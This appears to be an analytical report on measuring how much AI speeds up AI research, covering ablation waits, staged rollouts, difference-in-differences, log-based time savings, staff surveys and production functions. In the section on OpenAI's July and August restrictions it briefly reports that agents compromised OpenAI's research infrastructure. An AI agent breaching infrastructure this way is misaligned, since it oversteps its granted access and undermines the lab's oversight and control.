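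The wait could still produce some useful data. Staff keep the older models, so the data would compare the new model with its predecessor. Anthropic could check how quickly its capabilities researchers fix bugs and launch experiments just before the wait ends and just after. Because the rule sets the date, teams can't choose to start using the model in a week that suits them. The rule covers only research meant to improve future models, so alignment researchers could presumably use the new model from the start. Anthropic could check whether their work sped up earlier than the capabilities researchers' work.

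However, fourteen days is too short to see an effect on most research results, and staff who know when the wait ends can save suitable tasks until then. The wait also begins at the same point for every model. If a lab always spends the first two weeks after training testing a new model and returns to research in the third, output will rise around the end of the wait whether or not the new model helps. Anthropic could learn much more by randomizing the length of the wait for each team, say between 14 and 60 days.

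The first wait is particularly hard to interpret because Anthropic made other changes that autumn. It delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next generation of models from November to January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. The Straits Times adds that Anthropic had pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model. If capabilities research slowed that winter, the staff moves would explain it at least as well as the lack of access to the model.

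Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports estimates of the wait's effect from a computer model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 14-day wait that a developer kept up throughout the takeoff would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These figures don't measure how much AI contributes to research, because any such model is built on assumptions about that contribution.

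### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August

OpenAI imposed its restrictions more abruptly and published figures on what followed. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter controls. The computing power going to reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reorganized their work. On August 7, OpenAI confined its Astra model to higher-security research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

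In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2% in the week after August 7. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that the other models had been using almost three times as many chips as the Astra class, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that this happened at a company that wanted its restriction to work.

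The data show how quickly a lab moves its computing power when it can no longer use it as planned, but not the effect of AI assistance. They count chips used for training and experiments on Astra, where the model was the subject of the research. Researchers may also have lost some of Astra's help with their work, but these figures would not show it. The 59.2% is also an imperfect measure of the restriction's effect, because it starts from a period, July 20 to August 6, when most Astra computing went to testing new safety and security measures, and some of those tests might have ended that week anyway.

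The restriction may still have hindered research even if the total stayed nearly constant, because researchers had presumably assigned the chips to Astra expecting to learn more from it than from older models. Similar substitution would affect an ablation period that withheld only one model. Staff would switch to the next best model within days, and the result would measure the gap between the two.

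August also had the most experiments per active experimenter of any month since OpenAI began tracking the number in January 2025. The count might have been higher still without the restrictions on researchers' strongest model, because OpenAI's available compute had grown significantly since 2025 and its researchers were using agents more every month. The count also leaves out anyone who ran no experiments, which could include people whose work the restrictions had stopped.

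## Can a staged rollout inside one lab serve as an experiment?

A lab can measure a new AI tool's effect without taking AI away from anyone if it gives the tool to some teams earlier than others. The teams still waiting show how the work goes without it, and they wait only a few weeks or months. Because they keep their older AI tools, the comparison measures only what the new tool adds.

### Comparing early teams with late ones

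Difference-in-differences compares how much the early teams' output changed after they got the tool with how much the late teams' output changed over the same period. This keeps the lab from crediting AI with the effects of new chips and new hires, as it would if it looked only at the early teams before and after they got the tool. It also keeps the lab from crediting AI with any advantage the early teams already had, which would happen if it compared the two groups at a single moment.

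Suppose the early teams complete 20 useful experiments a month before they get a new agent and 36 afterwards, while the late teams, still without the agent, go from 10 to 12. If the early teams would also have improved by 20% without the agent, they would have reached 24, so the agent made them 1.5 times as productive (36 ÷ 24). If they would instead have gained two experiments a month, as the late teams did, they would have reached 22, and the estimate would be 1.64 times. The lab should therefore choose between these assumptions before it sees the data.

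The calculation assumes parallel trends and no spillover. Parallel trends means that both groups would have followed parallel paths on average if nobody had received the treatment (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2018, *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*). No spillover means that the tool doesn't affect people who were not given it.

Parallel trends fails if managers give the agent first to teams whose projects are about to speed up. Analysts usually check whether the groups' output followed similar trends beforehand. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) made this check at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted for review. Early adopters had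 already been far more productive than their colleagues, but adopters' output was not pulling ahead in the months before they started using AI. This supports parallel trends, though the check would miss a developer who took up AI and an easier project in the same month. A lab can deal with this by randomizing the order in which teams get the tool.

Even if the rollout order is random, teams that know their start date may save up work for the agent. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), a survey of these methods, notes that the usual notation rules out such anticipation.

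### When teams that have the tool serve as controls

Staggered timing creates a subtler problem when a tool's effect grows as people learn to use it. Suppose a team is 1.2 times as productive as before in its first month with the tool and 1.5 times as productive in its second. Team A gets the tool in February, team B in March, and nothing else changes. In February, A's output rises 20% and B's stays flat, so comparing them gives the correct first-month effect. In March, B's output rises 20%, but A's rises 25% (from 1.2 to 1.5 times its original level) because A is still learning. An analyst who used A as the control for B would conclude that the tool made B 4% less productive (1.2 ÷ 1.25 = 0.96).

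The standard regression makes this comparison implicitly. It adjusts for each team's usual level and each month's general change, then estimates a single effect for the tool. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that this estimate is a weighted average of many two-group comparisons. *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences* (2021) explains that some of these use an early group, already treated, as the control for a later one. For teams A and B, with data from January to March, the regression gives 1.07x, although neither team ever gained less than 1.2x. The regression works if the effect is the same for every team and never changes, but *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) shows that it is not generally reliable otherwise.

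Callaway and Sant'Anna fix this by estimating a separate effect for each group of teams that started together, in each later month, and then averaging the results. They use as controls only teams that don't have the tool yet or never get it. In the example, this method keeps the February comparison and discards the March one, so the estimate is 1.2x.

The repair can't recover the 1.5x, because by March every team has the tool. *Difference in Differences with Time-Varying Covariates* (2022) makes the general point that once everyone is treated, there is no comparison group from then on. To measure a tool's effect after a year of use, a lab has to keep some teams without it for that year.

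The estimated effect of AI in He and colleagues' data depended heavily on the method. In their baseline regression, developers opened 42% more pull requests after adopting AI. Allowing for each calendar month separately reduced this to 22%. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method gave 18% and another repaired method gave 14%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. By early 2026 almost everyone had adopted AI, so the repaired methods relied on a small group of holdouts, whose output was also rising.

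He and colleagues think the repaired figures are too low, because they assume that shared rise would have happened anyway. Their main estimate, which lets the benefit grow with use, is 1.46x by April 2026. Output per active developer across the company had risen 2.09-fold by then. They conclude that AI's effect on the company was between about 1.5x, if AI caused none of the shared rise, and 2.09x, if it caused all of it. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because productive developers also accumulate more AI use.

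### How a tool affects teams that don't have it

Some of the holdouts were getting help from AI. Of the 113 developers who never adopted it according to the usage logs, 36 had written at least one pull request that the company labeled as AI-created. Counting those 36 as adopters raised the baseline estimate from 42% to 51%. After June 2025, AI also reviewed 82% of all pull requests, whether or not the author used AI that month.

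An AI lab has even more routes for spillover, because its teams work toward the same models. If a team with the new agent makes the shared training code faster, every team's experiments finish sooner. The team may also use the agent to build a tool for tracking failed experiments and share it with the other teams. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) quotes an engineer in a Microsoft survey who described "creating tools for our team and others to use".

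Research results spread even more easily. When one team learns that a mix of training data doesn't work, a single message saves every other team from testing it. People also change teams and take their habits and half-finished projects with them. If only a few people move, a researcher can exclude them from the data, but after a reshuffle like Anthropic's in autumn 2026, excluding everyone who moved could remove much of the sample.

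Suppose that half of a lab's staff get a new agent and their output rises to 1.5 times its old level. The other half's output rises to 1.2 times its old level, only because they use tools that the first half built with the agent. Difference-in-differences estimates the agent's effect as 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25x. In fact, the agent raised the first half's output to 1.5x and the whole lab's output by 35%. The comparison misses most of the benefit because it counts the second half's improvement as growth that would have happened without the agent.

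Competition for experiment compute has the opposite effect. If teams with agents submit more experiments to a shared queue, the other teams wait longer. Suppose each half of the lab starts with an output of 1, and the treated half rises to 1.2 only by taking compute from the other half, which falls to 0.9. The comparison gives 1.2 ÷ 0.9, or 1.33x, but the lab's total output has risen by only 5%. Giving everyone the agent might not raise total output by even 5%, because no untreated teams would be left to take compute from.

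The lab with the smaller gain has the better-looking result, and an analyst couldn't tell this from the two ratios. Both kinds of spillover could easily occur together, so even the direction of the error is hard to predict. Fixing each team's share of compute, as in an ablation period, would stop the queue from distorting the comparison, but agents that run many experiments might help much less under that rule.

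Code review at He and colleagues' company worked like such a queue. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. Developers who didn't use AI presumably waited for the same overloaded reviewers.

### What companies have found

Companies were running experiments of this kind before AI agents existed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes trials at three companies of GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly completed code as people typed. Microsoft and Accenture gave a random group access and made the others wait for months. The third company, an anonymous electronics manufacturer, staggered its rollout, inviting teams in random order over about six weeks.

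The table shows the change in weekly pull requests for people who adopted Copilot. The third column uses only the differences that random assignment created. The last column compares adopters with people who had not adopted, regardless of why each group did or didn't adopt.

| Company | Developers analyzed | Effect from random assignment (standard error) | Effect from comparing adopters with others (standard error) |
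|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2022–23 | 1,521 | +27% (13) | +8% (2) |
| Accenture, 2023 | 316 | +18% (19) | +53% (9) |
| Anonymous manufacturer, 2023 | 3,030 | +54% (43) | +2% (2) |
| Combined | 4,867 | +26% (10) | +6% (2) |

The widely cited 26% estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. The staggered rollout had the most developers of the three trials but was the least informative. Its interval runs from a 30% loss to a gain of almost 140%, because its teams differed in access for only a few weeks and developers' weekly output varies enormously. The last column's apparent precision is not a good reason to prefer it. Its figures are above the randomized estimates in some cases and below them in others, which could be due to chance or to who chose to adopt.

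The trials also show how hard it is to keep a control group. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders raised the figure, but by then the control group had heard about AI coding tools and was asking for them, and Microsoft ended the trial early. Accenture abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 42% of the participants. Including that trial's very noisy result lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

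Many people who were offered Copilot didn't use it, so Cui and colleagues scaled up the effect of the offer to estimate Copilot's effect on those who did. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the estimated effect of the offer was about 4% more pull requests, which scales up to 22% per adopter. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. If adopters also helped colleagues in the control group, the 22% figure is too low.

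Google's internal trial avoided spillovers by having people work separately. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 engineers the same coding task, which took an average of 96 minutes with AI and 114 without. After adjusting for the engineers' experience and habits, they estimated that AI reduced the time by about 21%, with an interval from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase. Like METR's trials, this one measured only task speed.

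The studies from 2025 and 2026 cover far better tools, but the main ones lack random assignment. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) applied the repaired methods to open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor. It found an initial rise in output that, according to Murphy-Hill and colleagues, was gone by the third month.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied Microsoft's own rollout of two coding agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI, in early 2026. They used the output of engineers who never used either agent to estimate what early adopters would have produced without them. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than estimated (interval 15% to 34%), and the gain had not clearly faded by the end of April. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, they found no effect, as expected if the method was sound. Everyone already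 had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is the agents' gain over older AI tools. The researchers were Microsoft employees evaluating products that include Microsoft's own, and the adopters had chosen to start early.

The untreated group doesn't stay untreated, possibly because engineers take up tools their colleagues use. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also found that an engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI in a given week were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the engineers under the same second-level manager were using it as when none were. They can't tell how much of this is influence and how much is similar people working near each other.

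### Designs that allow for spillover

A lab could randomly assign an AI tool to clusters of teams that share code and tools, instead of to individuals. Help that people give each other then stays mostly inside the cluster, where it counts as part of the AI tool's effect. Microsoft did this on a small scale in the Copilot trial, assigning 1,130 of its developers in teams of about six. Clusters of that size capture help between teammates but not the effect of a tool that spreads across a department.

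Larger clusters contain more of the spillover, but there are fewer of them, and people in the same cluster tend to have good and bad months together. If each cluster has m people and the correlation between their outputs is ρ, then n people provide only as much information as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent people. For 1,000 researchers in 10 clusters of 100, with a correlation of 0.1, that is about 92 independent people.

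With very few clusters, luck is hard to rule out. There are 20 ways to choose which three of six clusters go first, so all three early clusters would improve more than all three late ones by chance one time in 20. With four clusters, two early and two late, this would happen one time in six.

A lab could also vary the fraction of people who get the tool, which economists call a saturation design. Some departments, chosen at random, give it to a quarter of their staff and others to three-quarters. Suppose that people without the tool reach 1.05 times their old output in the first kind of department and 1.15 times in the second. The spillover evidently grows with the number of users, and a straight line through the two points puts it at 1.2x when nearly everyone has the tool. If the output of people without the tool fell instead, the users would probably be crowding them out of something, such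 as compute. The straight line may not hold, because a queue for chips that works well when half the lab has agents might jam when everyone does. Each fraction also needs several departments, so this design uses up clusters even faster.

A lab with good records could try to model exposure directly. A simple version is

log(output) = a + b × access + c × exposure

where access is 1 for teams with the tool and 0 for the rest, and exposure is the share of the code and tools a team relies on that comes from teams with access. Comparing early and late teams with equal exposure recovers only b, while the effect of a full rollout is b + c. In the shared-tools example, b corresponds to the 1.25x. If exposure there was one half, and half exposure was worth 1.2x, full exposure would be worth 1.44x (1.2 × 1.2). Giving everyone the agent would then make the lab 1.8 times as productive (1.25 × 1.44).

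That is far from 1.25x, and it depends entirely on the equation being right. The lab would need to know who influences whom, including through unrecorded conversations, and it would need some teams to be much more exposed than others. If a discovery reaches everyone in the same week, the model can't separate its effect from that of anything else that happened that week. The same problem left He and colleagues with a range from 1.5x to 2.09x.

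### One lab produces one model

All these designs need groups that are reasonably independent, and an AI lab may not have many. Its pretraining, reinforcement learning and data teams may have separate managers, but they compete for the same chips and depend on each other's code. A lab might find a dozen independent groups if it counts only who helps whom from day to day, but the whole lab is nearly a single group if it counts every way one team's work affects another's.

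This matters most for the quality of the finished model. Early and late teams contribute to the same model, so the lab has no separate models to compare. It can measure how much training compute each team's methods save, but those savings don't simply add up, because two teams may have removed the same inefficiency. Chan and colleagues propose tracking compute efficiency as a measure of progress, but that is also measured for a company or the whole industry rather than for each team.

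The lab also can't assume that faster teams mean a proportionally better product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. They estimate that AI tools, up to and including autonomous agents, cumulatively raised the number of saved code changes by 180%. The gain in released software was much smaller. In four large app marketplaces, they found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total use. AI research has different bottlenecks from app development, so the gap between code output and finished product may differ in size, but a lab that measured only its teams' code output would miss it.

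To compare finished models, an experimenter would have to assign AI tools to whole labs. Only a handful of labs are at the frontier, none would agree to get the tools last, and ideas spread between them.

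## What can be learned by adding up the time AI saves?

AI companies already have records of how their staff use AI, so they can estimate how much time it saves without withholding AI from anyone. An analyst samples tasks that people did with AI, estimates how long each would have taken without it, and compares this with the time people spent. The analyst then weights each kind of task by its share of the working day and adds up the results.

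METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with an agent and four hours in meetings. If the code would have taken 16 hours by hand, AI made the coding 4 times as fast. The whole day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI (16 + 4), so the researcher finished it 2.5 times as fast. An analyst can measure the eight hours worked fairly well, but has to guess the 16 hours, because nobody wrote that code by hand.

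### Estimates from chats and code

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) applied the method to 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai, the company's public chat service. For each conversation, Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional would have needed without AI and how many minutes the user had spent. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and the average time saving was about 80%, which is equivalent to working 5 times as fast.

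The users were members of the public, so these figures are weak evidence about AI research, but Anthropic's checks are relevant to any study that uses a model as the judge. Claude's estimates barely changed when Anthropic reworded the question, so they were consistent, but not necessarily accurate. To test their accuracy, Anthropic gave Claude the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks with known completion times. Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual times (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 0.67 for estimates by developers who knew the projects. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, and overall it was more likely to guess too high.

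METR's study is closer to AI research. Seven of METR's technical staff supplied 5,305 transcripts of their work with Claude Code in January 2026. One model summarized the transcripts, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful results. METR instructed the second model to leave out failed and abandoned work and time spent setting up the agents. METR measured the time people spent by counting every ten-minute window in which they had typed a message.

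The time savings ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x across the seven people. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound and believes the true gain in productivity was substantially lower. The model's estimates were usually higher than human ones, though typically within a factor of two or three, and METR had only 34 human estimates to check against. METR also asked several staff how many times faster they had completed a day's tasks with Claude Code than they would have without it, and every answer was below the model's central estimate for that person. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated how much AI helped them, so the model's estimates may be even more inflated than people's.

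Outsiders can use a similar method on public code. Epoch AI studied the repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three models estimate how long each of 7,524 merged pull requests would have taken one experienced engineer without AI, then added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors by working day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of estimated work.

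A year earlier the share was 2%, but that was only two of 101 days. It was 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025, which had 422 days of data, so the rise is large from either starting point. Any single estimate is much less certain. The three models' estimates almost always agreed on which pull requests were bigger, but for a typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

### OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays

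OpenAI used a different calculation for its claim that agents do three days' work for each human day. It added up how long agents ran across its research organization and divided the total into eight-hour workdays. Before June 2026, agents ran for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. That is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent per person running around the clock.

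Agents' running time is an input to research, like electricity. An agent might finish a person's day of work in ten minutes, or spend all night on something a person would have done in an hour. If OpenAI made its agents twice as fast and gave them the same tasks, the figure of 3.1 would fall by half, even though the researchers would be better off. To convert the figure to time saved, OpenAI would have to estimate how long people would have needed to produce the useful parts of the agents' output.

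The spending data have a similar limitation. In mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 a day of inference (the computing power needed to run a model) at OpenAI's customer prices. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. A company probably wouldn't keep using so much scarce computing power on agents if it saw no benefit, but these figures don't measure how large the benefit is.

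OpenAI's data on completed tasks are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A researcher who has to keep returning to such a task saves less than the full four to eight hours. OpenAI also excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes, so the success rates may not apply to all the agents' work.

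High-level planning was still a very small share of the agents' output, so their running time mostly replaced time spent building, running and troubleshooting experiments rather than deciding which research to do.

### What staff say when asked

A survey can cover the parts of a job that leave no log, such as thinking and meetings. The answers depend heavily on what people are asked to compare. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, using the questions in its *Claude at Work Survey*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a later poll of 130 people from its research teams. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly outside the AI companies, about speed and value.

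| Survey | What it asked | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?", with options such as "I get 20-40% more done in the same time" | 50% more (average) |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | How much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI models, on projects they would have worked on regardless | About 4x (median) |
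| METR, early 2026, speed | How much longer their tasks would have taken without AI | 3x (median) |
| METR, early 2026, value in months | How many months they would have needed without AI "to deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month" | Between 1.4x and 2x (median) |
| METR, early 2026, value in people | If people with the same skills but no AI had to replace them, "how many copies of you would it need to hire?" | Between 1.4x and 2x (median) |

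One of the answers in Anthropic's 2025 survey was "I get less done than before", where "before" could have meant having no AI or having last year's tools. The 2026 poll had a clearer baseline. It also covered only projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work they took on because AI made it easier.

Respondents may not have followed that instruction. Anthropic thinks the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than 4x, because many of them may not have thought carefully about such subtleties. Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that serial labor acceleration, its version of researcher uplift, was about 1.55x. It believes that Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in detail would also put the figure closer to 1.5x than 4x. That belief is based partly on private conversations, so outsiders can't check it.

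In a separate survey, Anthropic asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and only one said yes. The speedup could still be large, because a model that needs constant direction can make its users much faster even if it can't do their jobs.

METR's two value questions also measure different things. The months question asks how long one person would take to create the same value, so the person can skip anything unimportant. The copies question asks how many people would be needed. METR expected higher answers to the copies question, because several people have to coordinate, but found no clear difference of that kind. A third question asked what fraction of last month's value people could have produced without AI. Someone who would have needed two months should answer one half, but the typical answers to this question and the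 months question did not match. People apparently can't estimate this quantity precisely enough for the difference between 1.4x and 2x to mean much.

The highest answers look the least reliable. METR reviewed the seven people who had answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took the survey, so those with strong views about AI may be overrepresented. METR's own staff, who gave the lowest estimates, responded at a much higher rate. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made their estimates more accurate, or it may have led them to overcorrect. AI may also help less with their kind of work.

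METR recommends that AI companies survey managers or people who study productivity, since they are used to judging the value of other people's work. Redwood Research would rather ask employees who understand the different definitions of uplift, even if they are unrepresentative. Either approach would probably be better than a quick poll of everyone, though managers who approved the spending on AI have a reason to think it was worthwhile.

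### Why hours replaced are not hours saved

Surveys about speed and estimates from logs both tend to count Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick, at the full time they would have taken by hand. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes, and the engineer, who still splits the day equally, writes four documents and eight pull requests.

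There are two ways to calculate the time saved. The work the engineer did in a day before AI would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33x. The work the engineer does in a day with AI would have taken 12 hours without it instead of eight, a speedup of 1.5x. The increase in value lies between these figures because the extra pull requests are worth something, but the engineer didn't consider them worth the time they took to write without AI. METR calculates an increase of 1.41x if value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests.

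The gap widens as AI gets better at particular tasks. If a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the speedup is 1.67x on the old work and 3x on the new, and value rises 2.24x. Logs contain only the new work, so they give the highest of the three figures. METR's ordering depends on two assumptions, that people know how much AI helps with each task and that they choose the work that creates the most value. Neither is quite true of real staff, so the order can reverse.

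People seem to use AI for a good deal of work they would otherwise have skipped. In August 2025, Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it, including interactive dashboards, documentation, extra tests and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. When METR checked its transcript method, one employee reviewed eight pull requests and judged that the equivalent of three and a half would not have existed without AI. That work accounted for about 47% of the hours all eight would have taken by hand. If it were worth nothing, a measured speedup of 4x would really be about 2.1x. It was probably worth something, so the right figure would be higher than 2.1x.

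Anthropic's largest example is a cleanup of its API, the interface through which other software uses its models. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, because finding bugs in unfamiliar code is slow. Anthropic presents this as work that would not have happened without Claude.

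The fixes freed almost none of the team's time, since no one had been planning to spend the next four years on them. Anthropic could have assigned engineers to the job earlier but had not, which suggests that it valued the result at less than four years of their work. An analyst who credited all four years (48 months) of work to a 48-person team for April would therefore overstate the gain, concluding that a project supervised by one engineer had doubled the team's output that month.

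To find the hours saved, Anthropic would have to estimate what it would have done about the errors without Claude. Suppose it would have had someone fix the worst 50 by hand. Four years is about 8,000 working hours, or ten hours for each of the 800 fixes, so Claude saved about 500 hours, which is three months of one engineer's time. The other 750 fixes were an additional benefit. Their value depends on how often the errors interrupted people and how much each interruption slowed their work, neither of which can be estimated from the time needed to fix the errors by hand.

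### What the logs leave out

Logs also leave out much of the time people spend checking and repairing AI's work. In its study of chats, Anthropic told Claude to allow for relevant work outside the conversation, but Claude could not see that work. If a task would take 90 minutes by hand and takes 18 with Claude, the speedup appears to be 5x. If the user then spends 20 minutes checking the result in another program, the true speedup is about 2.4x (90 ÷ 38).

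Anthropic's 2025 survey found that some people spent significantly more time on the kinds of task they did with Claude. They generally said this was because they had to debug and clean up its code, or understand code they had not written. Some of the extra time was useful, for example when people tested their work more thoroughly. Repairs can also appear in a later session as a new task. METR's model judged each transcript separately, so it could count time saved on both the original work and the repair. METR's ten-minute windows are another source of error, because half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing counts as no time.

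Uncounted failures distort the estimates in the same direction. METR's model tended to count an agent's work as successful if the user left without complaining, although people also leave because they have given up. Counting failures can make a large difference. In January 2026, Anthropic roughly halved its forecast of AI's effect on economy-wide productivity after measuring how often Claude failed, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

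Even if a speedup is accurate for the logged tasks, it may not apply to similar tasks outside the logs. In its original forecast, Anthropic sorted conversations into standard occupational tasks and applied the time savings to all work of each type. METR objects that people choose which parts of a task to give to Claude. Someone might use Claude to turn source material into a memo, saving 80% of the time, but write the difficult memos by hand. A lab would make the same mistake if it measured how much agents sped up debugging and applied the result to all debugging, including the bugs that researchers chose to fix without agents.

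Logs contain few of the tasks AI does worst, so their bias runs opposite to that of METR's second trial, which missed many of the tasks AI does best. METR (2026) sees a bias similar to that of the logs in public reports of what AI has contributed to research, because companies and researchers are more likely to describe successes.

Logs can avoid the timing problem that simultaneous agents caused in that trial. In the transcript study, METR counted each ten-minute window only once, however many sessions were active. The employee with the largest time savings ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at a time, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR could not tell whether running more agents made that person more productive or produced more low-value work.

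Some omissions make AI look less useful than it is. METR's transcripts left out chat tools and other coding agents, and OpenAI's figures cover most but not all of its agent use. Logs also miss spillovers, such as the time colleagues save by using a tool that one engineer built with AI. The estimate of time without AI can also be too low when people work outside their specialty. An experienced interface designer might need a day to build a screen that would take a database engineer two weeks, including time to learn how. More often the estimate is too high, because METR's staff mostly did work they specialized in and were faster at it than the general engineer whose time the model was estimating.

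### Upper bounds and trends

These errors mostly inflate the result, so time savings estimated from logs are better evidence of the upper limit of AI's effect than of its actual size. Epoch AI describes its estimates as an upper bound on time saved. A low upper bound can rule out large effects. For example, the METR employee with savings of about 1.5x on work with Claude Code is unlikely to be 4 times as productive overall, unless AI helps that person far more with work outside the transcripts. The bound for the employee at 13x rules out very little.

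A lab could get a lower bound on the gain in value by having teams list their planned work before a new model arrives. It would later estimate how much time AI saved on those tasks alone, after subtracting the time spent checking and repairing AI's output. By METR's reasoning, this estimate should be no higher than the gain in value, because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. The time saved across all the work in the same teams' logs would give an upper bound. Bounds of 1.5x and 2x would be a useful answer, but if they were 1.5x and 10x, most of the apparent gain would depend on what the new tasks were worth.

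Logs are better at showing how time savings change than how large they are, because a constant error cancels out. Suppose a model's estimates are always twice the true savings. If the true figure rises from 1.5x to 3x over a year, the estimates rise from 3x to 6x, which is still a correct doubling. This makes the rise in Epoch AI's data more convincing than any of its individual estimates, since the same three models judged every pull request in the same way. The trend could still be too steep. As AI makes more tasks faster, people do more work they would once have skipped. Counting the time that work would have taken without AI as time saved inflates the estimates, and this error grows along with AI's real contribution.

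Surveys can show a trend only if they ask the same question each time. Anthropic's staff reported getting 50% more done in August 2025, and those polled in March 2026 reported producing about 4 times as much, but Anthropic had changed both the question and the mix of people answering. METR used the same wording to ask about March 2025, March 2026 and March 2027, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5x. But it asked about all three dates in a single survey, so the rise reflects what people remembered and expected in early 2026. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether their forecasts match what they later report.

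## How is faster work converted into faster progress?

If a lab's engineers write code four times as fast, its models will improve less than four times as fast, because coding is only part of a researcher's job and a lab needs chips as well as researchers. Economists model this with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. Its most important number is usually the elasticity, the percentage change in output for a 1% change in an input. If the elasticity of progress to research labor is 0.5, 10% more labor speeds up progress by about 5%.

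### From code to researcher uplift

The average Anthropic engineer merged about the same amount of code per day from 2021 to 2024. That amount began to climb in 2025 and reached 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

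In a note of July 2026, Kwa worked out what the 8x would mean for researcher uplift if each new line were as good as an old one. The calculation uses the Cobb-Douglas function, the simplest production function for more than one input:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, and "other work" is everything else, such as thinking, running experiments and talking to colleagues. If code increases 8-fold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^β. If researchers spent half their time coding, that factor is 8^0.5, or 2.83.

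The assumption that researchers spent half their time coding is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and the estimate depends heavily on it. The same 8x would give an uplift of 1.9x if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, and 4.3x if they had spent 70%. The calculation also assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x.

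### Why substitutability barely matters

Cobb-Douglas has a built-in assumption about how well code can replace other work. In reality the two might be more like left and right shoes, so that extra code is useless without extra ideas to go with it. Or they might be close substitutes. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function covers the whole range:

research output = [β × code^ρ + (1 − β) × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

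The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0 when researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions, 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case, and higher when one can easily replace the other. Nobody knows its value for AI research, so Kwa tried many. For each value, Kwa calculated how much AI must have sped up an hour of coding for code output to rise 8-fold, assuming researchers divide their time most productively.

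| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
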